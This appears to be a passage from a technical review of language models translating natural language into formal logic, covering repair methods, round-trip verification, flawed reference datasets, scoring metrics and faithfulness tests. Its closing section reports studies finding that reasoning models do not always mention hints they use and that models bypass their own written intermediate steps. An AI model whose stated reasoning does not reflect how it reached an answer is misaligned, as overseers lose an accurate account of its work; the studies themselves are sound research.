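Ni and colleagues conclude that further repair can make programs run without making them correct, and they allow two repairs in their own method. However, the drop in right answers after the third repair can't be due to repair. Only six programs still failed to run after two repairs, so a third could change at most six answers, but the number of right answers fell by 21. The difference must come from randomness between separate runs. The rise between zero and two repairs is also larger than repair could plausibly explain. Two repairs made 22 more programs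 run, and about nine of those would be right at the usual accuracy, but the number of right answers rose by 22.

More elaborate repair has produced small gains on the same puzzles. Logic-LM++, a successor to Logic-LM that refines its formulas in several steps and compares the versions in pairs, scored 21.2% with GPT-4, compared with 19.6% for Logic-LM.

*Beyond Self-Refinement*, a 2026 workshop paper, used GPT-4 and Prover9 on FOLIO to test whether repairing one formalization is better than choosing among several. Repair didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at 77.94%. Two selection methods each reached 79.90%. One chose between the original and repaired formulas, and the other combined several candidates, accounting for their uncertainty. The percentages fit the usual test set of 204 problems, where they would mean 159 and 163 correct answers. A difference of four problems is too small to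 show that selection is better.

A third method had the model write several chains of reasoning and turned each into formulas. It scored 84.31% on pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of three candidates gives the right label. A user would have to know the right label to pick that candidate. Three random guesses among True, False and Uncertain would score 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The 84.31% therefore can't be compared with the other two scores.

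### More samples and a test for a single answer

LINC's vote, which helped most with weaker models on FOLIO, is a way of choosing that doesn't require knowing the right label. Ni and colleagues tried a vote of the same kind on the law school puzzles and compared it with their own method, called Draft-and-Prune. These are GPT-4o's accuracies:

| Samples | Vote as in LINC | Draft-and-Prune |
|---|---|---|
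| 1 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 44.1% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 72.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% | 78.0% |

Voting over five samples raised accuracy by about six points, and more samples added almost nothing. On ProofWriter, accuracy was already 98.9% with one sample and reached 100% with ten.

Draft-and-Prune first has the model write a plan in English that lists the objects, their possible values and how each sentence will become a constraint. It generates plans at a temperature of 1, so that they differ, and writes a program from each plan at a temperature of 0. After up to two repairs to the program, Z3 checks each possible answer to the puzzle. The method discards the program if no answer fits or if several do. It then chooses the final answer by a vote over the answers from the remaining programs.

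Most of the improvement came from discarding programs that did not allow exactly one answer. With GPT-4 and 20 samples, this check raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Each question on the admission test has exactly one correct answer, so a program that allows two must be wrong. Mistranslations often drop a constraint or add an extra one, and either mistake can change the number of answers that fit.

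For their own method, Ni and colleagues count a program as running only if it also passes this test. With one sample from GPT-4o, the execution rate was 44.6%, even though about 97% of the programs ran without an error. Of the programs that passed the test, 89% gave the right answer. CLOVER, which translates sentences piece by piece, had an execution rate of 59.7%, and 78.3% of its formalizations that ran gave the right answer.

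The plans matter mainly because they vary between samples. With 20 samples, accuracy was 60.2% when GPT-4o wrote its plans at temperature 0 and 78.0% at temperature 1, although about 39% of the individual programs were correct in both cases. At temperature 1.3, the plans varied even more, but the programs got worse and accuracy fell to 70.9%.

GPT-4o still failed on 50 of the 230 puzzles. On 24, the test eliminated every program, and on 13 others, none of the remaining programs was right. On the last 13, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one. Twenty samples used about 125,000 tokens per puzzle, three times as many as 20 chains of thought. But voting among the 20 chains gave only 38.4% accuracy, so the extra tokens can't explain the whole difference.

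The method helps stronger models less. It raised DeepSeek-R1 from 83.0% with chain of thought to 93.8%, but the 2026 model Kimi-K2.5 scored about 95.5% with or without it. Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels in the test set and one question that belonged to a different puzzle, so 95.5% is close to the maximum.

LINC could use neither this test nor SatLM's check for ambiguity, because Uncertain is a legitimate label in FOLIO. Ni and colleagues did not test on FOLIO, but discarding programs made no difference on ProofWriter, which also has the label Uncertain.

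### Consistency, concrete cases and counterexamples

LINC could still adopt SatLM's check for contradictions and reject contradictory formulas or ask the model to try again. The check would have caught most of the wrong labels that the prover introduced in Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid system. NL2Logic takes a simpler precaution and answers Uncertain when the solver can prove both the conclusion and its negation.

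Most mistranslations, however, pass a consistency test. An empty list of premises is always consistent, and if a model writes TookLogic in one formula and Took in another, the two formulas share fewer predicates and are less likely to contradict each other.

Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, have the model generate specific instances of a problem's constraints and check the general formulas against them. For example, a correct formula for "Everyone who took logic passed" should rule out a case where Mia took logic and failed, but allow one where Bob never took logic and failed. The formula ∀x Passed(x) rules out both, so Bob's case exposes the error. The check depends on the model producing the right cases, but judging a single student's case may be easier than judging a formula with quantifiers.

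A solver can also find the useful cases itself if there are two candidate formulas for the same sentence. CLOVER compares candidates in this way, according to Canoğlu and Qara, by testing whether they are equivalent or looking for an interpretation that tells them apart. Suppose the sentence is "The show stops if anyone complains", and the candidates are

- (∃x Complains(x)) → Stops
- (∀x Complains(x)) → Stops

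A solver could find a situation with two people in which one complains, the other doesn't, and the show goes on. The second formula is true in that situation, but the first is false. The English sentence is also false there, so the first formula is the better translation.

This comparison works only if the candidates use the same predicates and differ in meaning. If every candidate contains the same mistake, the solver cannot tell them apart. That may be why CLOVER's results are mixed. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests with recent models, it averaged 72.6% on ProverQA, almost eight points above LINC. On FOLIO it scored 76.0%, two points below LINC, and on ProofWriter it was almost three points below.

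### Translating the formula back into English

To get a second candidate, a system can translate the first formula back into English and then formalize the result. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. It works as follows:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
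2. A separate call to the model translates the formula into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. A third call translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

All translations for a set of rules use one fixed signature, with nearly 200 predicates. Without it, the two formulas would fail the comparison if they used different names, even if they meant the same thing.

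If the formulas aren't equivalent, a model looks at both formulas and both English versions and decides which translation went wrong first. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones, and compares the formulas again. It can do this up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues also tried starting over from the original rule each time, without a diagnosis. These are the shares of rules that passed:

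| Rules | Model | No repair | Starting over | Diagnosis and repair | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, which labelled the first translation faulty in 83% of cases for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. The instructions told it to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction, it labelled the first translation faulty in only 9% and 16% of the cases they retested. In two repeat runs with Claude, diagnosis no longer beat starting over on the wildlife rules but still did on the traffic rules.

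Twenty-six rules never passed with any kind of repair for at least one of the models. Some needed a predicate that the signature lacked, so the two formalizations used different substitutes. Others had complicated combinations of "and" and "or", speed limits or other thresholds that depended on a second condition, or exceptions. An exception could become a positive statement in the English version and then a formula with the opposite meaning.

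### Does passing mean that the formula is right?

Amrollahi and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms. Errors were more common among the failures, but with only four errors in total, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about one time in five.

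For the other test, a small language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues use "drift" for pairs that the model classified as unrelated or contradictory. Before any repair, the drift rate was 15% for rules that passed and 24% for those that failed. The model is unreliable on legal text, but the difference suggests that passing is some evidence of a good translation.

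Repair improved the pass rate much more than it reduced drift. Across the four combinations of rules and models, diagnosis and repair by the same model raised the number of passes from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number of drifting rules fell only from 86 to 80. One reason is that the fault often lay in the last step, which translates the back-translation into a second formula. Claude blamed this step in more than half of its diagnoses. Repairing it can make a rule pass, but it leaves the first formula, the one a user would want to rely on, unchanged.

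There is also a problem with the comparison itself. If the second and third translations are perfect, the second formula will always be equivalent to the first, even if the first is nonsense. A mistake in the first formula shows up only if something changes on the way back, for example because the model corrects it. Suggestive predicate names make that likely. Suppose a model translates "Everyone who took logic passed" as ∀x (TookLogic(x) ∧ Passed(x)), which means that everyone took logic and passed. There are then several possible outcomes:

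| Back-translation | Second formula | Comparing the formulas | Comparing the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone took logic and passed." | the same wrong formula | passes | reveals the mistake |
| "Everyone who took logic passed." | the correct formula | reveals the mistake | passes |
| "Everyone who took logic passed." | the same wrong formula | passes | passes |

In the first row, the back-translation is literal, so both formulas contain the mistake. In the other two, the model guesses the formula's intended meaning from the names and writes a correct sentence, so a check that compares only the English versions would miss the mistake. Comparing the formulas catches it in the second row but not in the third, where the model repeats the mistake when it formalizes the corrected sentence.

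Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas can agree and still be wrong, for instance if both leave out the same condition. They also observed that the back-translations tended to repeat the predicate names word for word, which shows that the names influence the English. They did not measure how often a name leads the model to correct a wrong formula. An experiment could test this by planting known mistakes in the formulas and comparing back-translations made with the usual names to those made with neutral labels whose meanings are listed separately.

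The outcome in the third row is most likely when a model consistently makes the same mistake. Using a different model for the second formalization might reduce this risk, but these experiments used the same model for all three translations.

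## Comparing a model's formulas with expert translations

Checking a formula by a round trip through English can miss a mistake that the model makes twice. If an expert has formalized the sentence, a solver can compare the model's formula directly with the expert's, known as the reference formula.

Comparing each sentence's formula with an expert translation also shows where the model went wrong, something the final label can't show. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who created FOLIO, judged GPT-4's translations by running the formulas for each story through an inference engine and counting the correct labels. This method works whatever predicates the model uses. But Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that one mistranslated sentence can make a label wrong just as six can. Some mistranslations also leave the label unchanged.

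Reference formulas take a lot of work to produce. FOLIO required 980 hours for about 3,800 pairs of sentences and formulas, or about 15 minutes per pair, including the time spent writing and reviewing the English. Only specialists in first-order logic reviewed the formulas.

### Where the paired datasets come from

| Dataset | Who wrote the English | Who wrote the formulas | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
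| FOLIO | people | people | about 3,800 |
| MALLS | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | about 28,000 |
| ProverQA | a language model | a program | about 17,000 |
| Grade Grinder corpus | people | students | about 280 |

The figures come from the survey by Brunello and colleagues.

FOLIO's annotators at first formalized similar sentences in different ways, so Han and colleagues wrote a protocol. A formula should stay close to the structure of its sentence, ignore tense, and split a word's meaning into several predicates only when necessary. "John is a bachelor" becomes Bachelor(John), with no separate predicates for being a man and being unmarried. In FOLIO's English sentences, "either … or" always means one or the other but not both.

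*Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes MALLS, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote both the sentence and the formula in each pair. To keep the topics varied, a program counted words and three-word phrases and instructed GPT-4 to avoid the ones it had used too often. GPT-4 also tended to pack a lot of meaning into one predicate, such as ColorChangedToRed for a ripening fruit, so the program looked for long names and prompted GPT-4 for simpler ones. A parser removed formulas with bad syntax. Nobody checked the meanings rigorously, and Yang and colleagues recommended the data for training, not evaluation.

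A later version of MALLS has a test set of 1,000 pairs that annotators checked, but the annotation guidelines were faulty. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they accepted ∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)), which is true if just one turtle has a shell and can swim. They even accepted ∃x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)), which is true whenever something is not a turtle.

In ProverQA, a program first generates the formulas, and a language model then writes a story to fit them. The logic is correct by construction, but the story may not express it exactly.

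The Grade Grinder corpus, which Barker-Plummer and colleagues collected, contains answers students submitted to an online tutor for a logic textbook. The sentences describe the shapes, sizes and positions of blocks, and all the exercises share predicates such as Cube, Larger and Between. An automatic grader marked each answer right or wrong. The corpus has never been public, so models are less likely to have seen it in training.

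### Four ways to compare two formulas

Suppose the sentence is "Everyone who took logic passed" and the reference formula is ∀x (TookLogic(x) → Passed(x)). The table scores three formulas a model might write. Only the top one is correct. It means that everyone who didn't pass didn't take logic, which is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Model's formula | Exact match | BLEU | LE score | Equivalent |
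|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (¬Passed(x) → ¬TookLogic(x)) | no | 0.58 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| ∀x (TookLogic(x) ∧ Passed(x)) | no | 0.76 | 2 of 4 | no |
| ∃x (TookLogic(x) → Passed(x)) | no | 0.91 | 4 of 4 | no |

Exact match requires the same symbols in the same order, so it rejects every correct formula that the expert happened to write differently.

BLEU is a measure from machine translation. For each sequence length from one to four symbols, it is based on the share of sequences in the model's formula that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the model's formula is shorter than the reference. If every name, variable, connective and bracket counts as one symbol, the shares for the formula with ∧ are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, which gives 0.76. The correct formula scores lowest because it arranges its symbols differently from the reference,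 while the formula with ∃ scores highest because only its first symbol is wrong.

Two formulas are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same structures, which a solver can test, as in the round-trip experiments. This test gives the right result for all three formulas, but it scores a long formula with one mistake the same as a completely wrong one.

Yang and colleagues introduced the LE score to give partial credit. It treats each predicate as a simple statement that is either true or false, and measures the share of combinations on which the two formulas agree. Here is the calculation for "P implies Q" and "P and Q":

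| P | Q | P → Q | P ∧ Q | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | false | yes |
| false | true | true | false | no |
| false | false | true | false | no |

The score is 2 of 4. The calculation ignores quantifiers, so replacing "for all" with "there is" does not lower the score. The formula with ∃ gets a perfect score even though it is true whenever at least one person did not take logic.

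A correct formula can also lose points. In an example from Brunello and colleagues, the reference formula means that every x that is a country and in the EU is an EU country. The model's formula uses a single predicate, CountryInEU, for both conditions. It scores 7 of 8 because the two formulas differ in truth value when CountryInEU is true and Country is false. That case is impossible, since every country in the EU is a country.

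### When two correct formulas use different predicates

As in the tests of fine-tuned translators, a correct formula counts as wrong if its predicate names differ from those in the reference, so the symbols must be matched before the formulas are compared.

Vossel and colleagues matched predicates by edit distance, the number of letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. This works for FourSides and FourSided but fails for Doctor and Physician, and it could match Hired with Fired. According to the survey by Brunello and colleagues, the LE score uses whichever matching of predicates gives the highest score. Taken literally, this rule would give a perfect score to a reversed implication, because pairing TookLogic with Passed and Passed with TookLogic undoes the reversal.

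Matching symbols one to one doesn't work when two formulas divide the sentence differently. For example, one formula may use the single predicate PassedSomeExam(x) where the other uses an expression with a quantifier and two predicates. Since a formalization is correct only relative to a signature, both versions may be correct, and neither should be counted as a mistake just because they differ.

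### Giving the model the vocabulary

In their 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues separate writing a formula from choosing its signature and giving each symbol a meaning. They test only the writing, which avoids the matching problem. The model receives a sentence and a list of symbols with English glosses, and Z3 checks whether its formula is equivalent to the reference.

The study used 159 sentences from the Grade Grinder corpus and 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training portion, with handwritten glosses. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini and two open Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but contained no worked examples, and each model answered it five times.

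A model could do well at this by memorizing FOLIO or by mechanically replacing words with symbols. Brunello and colleagues therefore added two tasks with freshly generated formulas. In one, the model picks the correct formula from a list that also contains up to eight altered copies, each with one connective, quantifier or negation changed. In the other, it ranks seven formulas by how close they are to the sentence. To succeed, it must put the correct formula and an equivalent one at the top, and two versions of the negation at the bottom.

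| Task | Source | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | Grade Grinder | 84% | 94% | 84% | 85% |
| Translating | FOLIO | 73% | 80% | 72% | 74% |
| Picking | Grade Grinder | 88% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Picking | FOLIO | 89% | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Ranking | Grade Grinder | 32% | 89% | 46% | 57% |
| Ranking | FOLIO | 44% | 82% | 57% | 66% |

Random guessing would pick the correct formula out of nine about 11% of the time and produce the correct ranking less than 1% of the time. Brunello and colleagues conclude that the models, particularly o3-mini, grasp the logic of single sentences. The ranking results support this conclusion for o3-mini, since neither memory nor word-by-word substitution would explain them. They support it less strongly for GPT-4o-mini, which translated most sentences correctly but failed most of the rankings.

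They also tested two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These did much worse, scoring at most 37% on the ranking task, so general similarity in meaning is probably not enough for ranking.

The study helps explain why earlier results disagreed. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4's formulas for FOLIO gave the right label 52% of the time without examples in the prompt, and about 64% with them. Yang and colleagues reported an LE score of 0.855 for GPT-4 on the same dataset. The same translation ability can produce both results. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.9, it gets all six formulas of a story right only 53% of the time. The LE score, however, can be high even when formulas are wrong. In the 2025 study it was between 0.91 and 0.94 for every model on both datasets. On the Grade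 Grinder sentences, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini differed by one point in LE score and by ten points in logical equivalence.

But these results don't test whether a model can choose its own symbols. The supplied symbols show how finely to divide a sentence, and the model translates one sentence at a time, so it cannot write TookLogic in one formula and Took in the next. Many of LINC's failures came from choices like these. Brunello and colleagues leave the choice of vocabulary, or signature, to future work, and their later survey found no study that directly measures how good a model's signature is.

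### Errors in the reference formulas

All four models did worse on FOLIO than on the Grade Grinder corpus, even though the Grade Grinder formulas are more complex and the exercises challenge advanced undergraduates. Brunello and colleagues suspected errors in FOLIO's reference formulas, so they inspected 302 sentences on which GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini had failed in all five runs. They found that the reference formula was wrong for 93 of them.

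Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a systematic review in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. A doctoral student and a research fellow checked FOLIO's validation portion and the first 100 pairs of the MALLS test set. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9% of cases for FOLIO and 7% for MALLS, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The study also included 213 items from the Grade Grinder corpus for comparison.

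| | FOLIO | MALLS | Grade Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% | 0% |
| of these, bad syntax | 10.5% | 3% | 0% |
| of these, wrong meaning | 32% | 39% | 0% |
| Ambiguous English | 17.8% | 51% | 8.4% |

An earlier version of *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) put the shares of wrong formulas at 39% and 36%, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the reviewers' judgment.

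The error rate for FOLIO is lower per sentence. Of the 275 items, 202 are single conclusions and 73 are whole stories with about six premises each, and one bad premise makes a story count as wrong. If every faulty story contained only one bad premise, about 18% of the 640 sentences would have a wrong formula. The true share is probably higher, because the one story Brunello and colleagues print in full has mistakes in at least three premises, including the misspelled predicate "Studen" and a missing bracket.

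A sentence counts as ambiguous if the same vocabulary allows several defensible formulas that are not equivalent. "Some pets are not mammals" could mean that at least one pet is not a mammal or that at least two are not, and FOLIO's formulas vary in which reading they use. "An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission …" could state a sufficient condition or a full definition. A model gets no credit for a good formula if the annotator chose a different reading.

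Brunello and colleagues then had three models translate the items and scored them against the original references and the corrected ones:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

On the original FOLIO items, the models were within four points of each other. With the corrections, Gemma was well ahead, so the errors had hidden most of its advantage. On the unambiguous items alone, Gemma reached 83% on FOLIO and 94% on MALLS. Some of the improvement may come from the corrected vocabulary that the models also received. In MALLS, for example, the reviewers split WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents into two predicates.

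The review also affects the accuracy experiments. For 18% of the conclusions, the label Z3 derived from FOLIO's original formulas differed from the dataset's label. Most of these conflicts came from bad formulas, but the reviewers also changed 17 of the 202 labels. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 92% against the original labels. Olausson and colleagues removed some of these problems when they dropped 22 conclusions from LINC's test.

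Models can reduce the work of such reviews. In a simulation, Gemma judged each formula as right, wrong or unclear and proposed corrections where it saw a problem. A reviewer assumed to make no mistakes then checked the doubtful items first. After the reviewer had checked 20% of the items, 90% of FOLIO was correct, compared with 76% when the reviewer checked the original data in random order. More than 97% of the formulas that Gemma accepted were correct.

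### What agreement with a reference shows

If the expert's formula is correct and the sentence has only one reading, a formula equivalent to the expert's is a faithful translation, given the meanings of the symbols. No verdict on a conclusion can establish this. Equivalence is the most direct evidence of faithfulness available, because the solver compares the two formulas in every possible structure and not just for one conclusion.

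Disagreement is harder to interpret. For a FOLIO sentence about a new television series named Westworld debuting on HBO in 2016, the reference formula is Debut(westworld, year2016). o3-mini added TVSeries(westworld), which makes its formula closer to the sentence, but Z3 correctly reports that the two formulas are not equivalent. Both omit HBO. The difference may not matter for the story, because another premise may supply the missing fact, but comparing sentences one at a time can't take that into account.

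A match also doesn't show how the model arrived at the formula. It might have translated the sentence, remembered the dataset, or worked out the answer to the whole problem first. Because a reference fixes the vocabulary in advance, agreement on single sentences doesn't guarantee that the model could choose its own predicates for a new text and use them consistently.

### Mistakes by people and by models

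FOLIO's annotators were mostly students with training in logic, so their errors can be compared with those of language models. In these three cases from the 2025 study, o3-mini wrote a correct formula and lost the point because of the reference:

| English | FOLIO's formula | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Some musicians love music. | ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) | Something is not a musician or loves music. |
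| Each building is tall. | ∀x (Building(x) → ¬Tall(x)) | No building is tall. |
| If K is neither beneficial to people nor an apple, it is a red fruit. (shortened) | ¬(Benefit(k) ∧ Apple(k)) → RedFruit(k) | If K lacks either property, it is a red fruit. |

GPT-4 made similar mistakes in MALLS. For "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", its formula meant that every relaxing vacation includes both, which reverses the rule. With the predicates matched by name, this formula would get an LE score of 12 out of 16 against the corrected one.

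Errors of meaning were about as common in FOLIO, which people wrote, as in MALLS, which GPT-4 wrote, but the two datasets differed more in syntax. A quarter of the faulty items in FOLIO had bad brackets, misspelled symbols or similar slips, compared with 3 of 42 in MALLS. This comparison is somewhat biased in GPT-4's favor, because a parser had already removed the formulas it couldn't read.

According to the survey by Brunello and colleagues, Thatikonda and colleagues trained a model in 2024 to repair translations, using sentences paired with a deliberately damaged formula and the correct one.

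In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B failed on about the same number of sentences, but only around half of the failures were on the same ones. o3-mini mostly failed where GPT-4o-mini also failed. Combining samples from different model families might therefore correct more errors than taking ten samples from one model.

### Translating reasoning steps that are wrong

The sentences in these datasets are mostly plausible, so the tests show little about how a model translates a false one. A faithful translator has to preserve the mistake. This is important when checking a chain of thought by formalizing each step, since the purpose is to find the steps that don't follow.

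Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) test this in *FaithformBench* without reference formulas. They took mathematical reasoning steps that people had marked as valid and altered each one to make it invalid, for example by changing a number. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. A prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the system has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the system has removed the step's error, which the paper calls "silent correction".

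In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached a result containing the number 45, which was changed to 51 to make an invalid version. A specialized translator called Kimina declared x to be a real number in the valid step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so every conclusion follows from the assumption, and the prover accepted the invalid step.

The benchmark contains 12,784 reasoning steps, along with altered versions of them. All four specialized translators often silently corrected invalid steps, and the ones that were best at keeping valid steps valid made the most of these corrections. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer, possibly because specialized translators have learned mainly from true statements and have had little training in writing false ones.

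Cornish and colleagues also use the failures to calculate a minimum rate of unfaithful translation. Suppose a system translates 100 valid steps and 100 altered ones. The prover refutes 4 of the valid steps and proves 30 of the altered ones, and another 10 translations have bad syntax. At least 44 of the 200 translations, or 22%, are then unfaithful, provided that the valid steps are in fact valid and the altered ones are not. A weak prover can make this figure too low but not too high, because it can miss failures but doesn't produce false ones.

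The rate is a minimum because a translation can change the meaning of a step without changing whether it is valid. A system that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would pass the whole test, even though its formulas would contain none of the original reasoning.

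## Experiments on whether the answer depends on the formulas

When a model writes formulas and then picks the answer itself, as in LINC's Scratchpad baseline, it may base both on the English premises. The answer can therefore agree with the formulas without depending on them.

To test whether an answer depends on a written reasoning step, researchers can change the step, leave the problem alone, and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes tests of this kind on ordinary chains of thought, such as adding mistakes to them. Other tests plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reports that reasoning models do not always mention the hints they use.

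The result of an edit can be hard to interpret. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a step in a chain of thought has a shopper with 5 apples buy 3 more and end up with 8, and the edited version has her buy 7 more and end up with 12. The model's answer depends on the step if it continues with 12, and doesn't if it continues with 8 as though nothing had changed. But the model may also correct the 7 to the 3 given in the problem, in which case it processed the step and had a good reason to reject it.

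### Editing checklists, queries and traces

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure that the model writes. Each edit to the structure therefore implies exactly one answer.

| Task | The model receives | It writes | The edit | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | a student's answer in chemistry | a checklist of true/false items; the grade is the number marked True | flips an item | 1,233 |
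| AVeriTeC | a claim, with questions and evidence | yes/no answers that lead to a verdict | flips answers | 178 |
| TabFact | a statement and a table | a formal query that tests the statement | changes a column or operator | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | a short Python function and an input | the value of each variable, line by line | changes a value | 788 |

The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with the Qwen models' reasoning mode switched off. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. If the structure was wrong, they replaced it with the right one (a correction). If it was right, they edited it so that it implied a different answer (a counterfactual edit). They then inserted the new structure at the start of the model's reply, followed by words such as "Final grade:", so the model generated only the answer and could not dispute the structure first.

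In a CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input and returns twice the result. For the input 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7. A model that uses the trace should now answer 14, while one that goes back to the code will answer 8.

Let mᵢ be the structure the model wrote for problem i, yᵢ its answer, and C(mᵢ) the answer that the rule computes from the structure. A star marks the structure and the answer after the edit. The two scores are

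F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ\*) = yᵢ\*]

where N is the number of problems and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. F_ID is the share of problems on which the model's answer fits its own structure. F_Strong also requires the new answer to fit the edited structure. These are the averages over the 12 models, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

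| Task | Fits before the edit (F_ID) | Fits after the edit | Fits both times (F_Strong) | Gap between F_ID and F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

(Somov and colleagues put the three larger gaps at around 18 to 23 points, which matches the averages without the largest model.)

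The Qwen models on CRUXEval show the clearest sign that models bypass the structure. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of answers that fit the model's own trace rose from 26% to 74%, but the share that fit the edited trace fell from 26% to 17%. A model that is good at reading code can compute the result from the function without the trace. On RiceChem, where a grade is hard to guess without filling in the checklist, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points.

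Models usually followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing the structure makes a right answer wrong more easily than it makes a wrong answer right. But the corrections were all made on problems where the model had got the structure wrong, and those problems were probably harder. Corrections are also a weaker test of dependence, because a model that ignores the structure and solves the problem from the text will still give the answer the corrected structure implies.

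### How much of the gap is difficulty in computing?

A model may try to follow a checklist and miscount. In one of the paper's RiceChem examples, Qwen-3 8B gave a grade of 6 after marking only four items True. (Somov and colleagues describe this checklist as supporting a 6.)

Such slips can produce a large gap even if the model always uses the structure. Suppose it applies the rule correctly with probability p, independently each time. Then F_ID is p, F_Strong is p², and the gap is p(1 − p). For p = 0.63, the average on RiceChem, the gap is 23 points, more than the 18 that Somov and colleagues measured.

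The drop after the edit is better evidence. It is only 5 points on RiceChem but about 15 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. For the largest Qwen model on CRUXEval, it is 57 points. Random slips can't explain that, since doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4. On AVeriTeC, some of the drop could come from confusion about the rule, because the instructions don't state how the yes/no answers combine into a verdict.

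Somov and colleagues also had models pass the structure to a program that computed the answer. This reduced most gaps to less than 0.03, or 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which had trouble writing the call to the program. (The size of the reduction is uncertain, since the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap on AVeriTeC as 0.41 in one place and 0.63 in another.)

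They take this as confirmation that much of the gap came from difficulty in computing. For CRUXEval, however, they take the same result as confirmation that capable models had been bypassing the trace. The result can't distinguish the two explanations because using the program removes both causes at once. The model only has to copy the structure, so it no longer has to compute anything or has a chance to answer from the text.

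The experiment supports LINC's design, in which a prover computes the answer, but it can't rule out the early solving that Amonkar and colleagues found in reasoning traces.

Dependence also has a price, as the average accuracies show:

| Task | No structure | Structure, then the model answers | Structure, then a program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 82% | 59% | 50% |
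| TabFact | 41% | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | not tested | 40% | 30% |

(The "No structure" column leaves out the largest model.) When a program computes the answer, every relevant mistake in the structure affects the result, whereas a model that writes a bad query can still answer correctly without relying on it. Chain of thought has a similar advantage over LINC on FOLIO because a premise missing from the formulas is still available in the English text.

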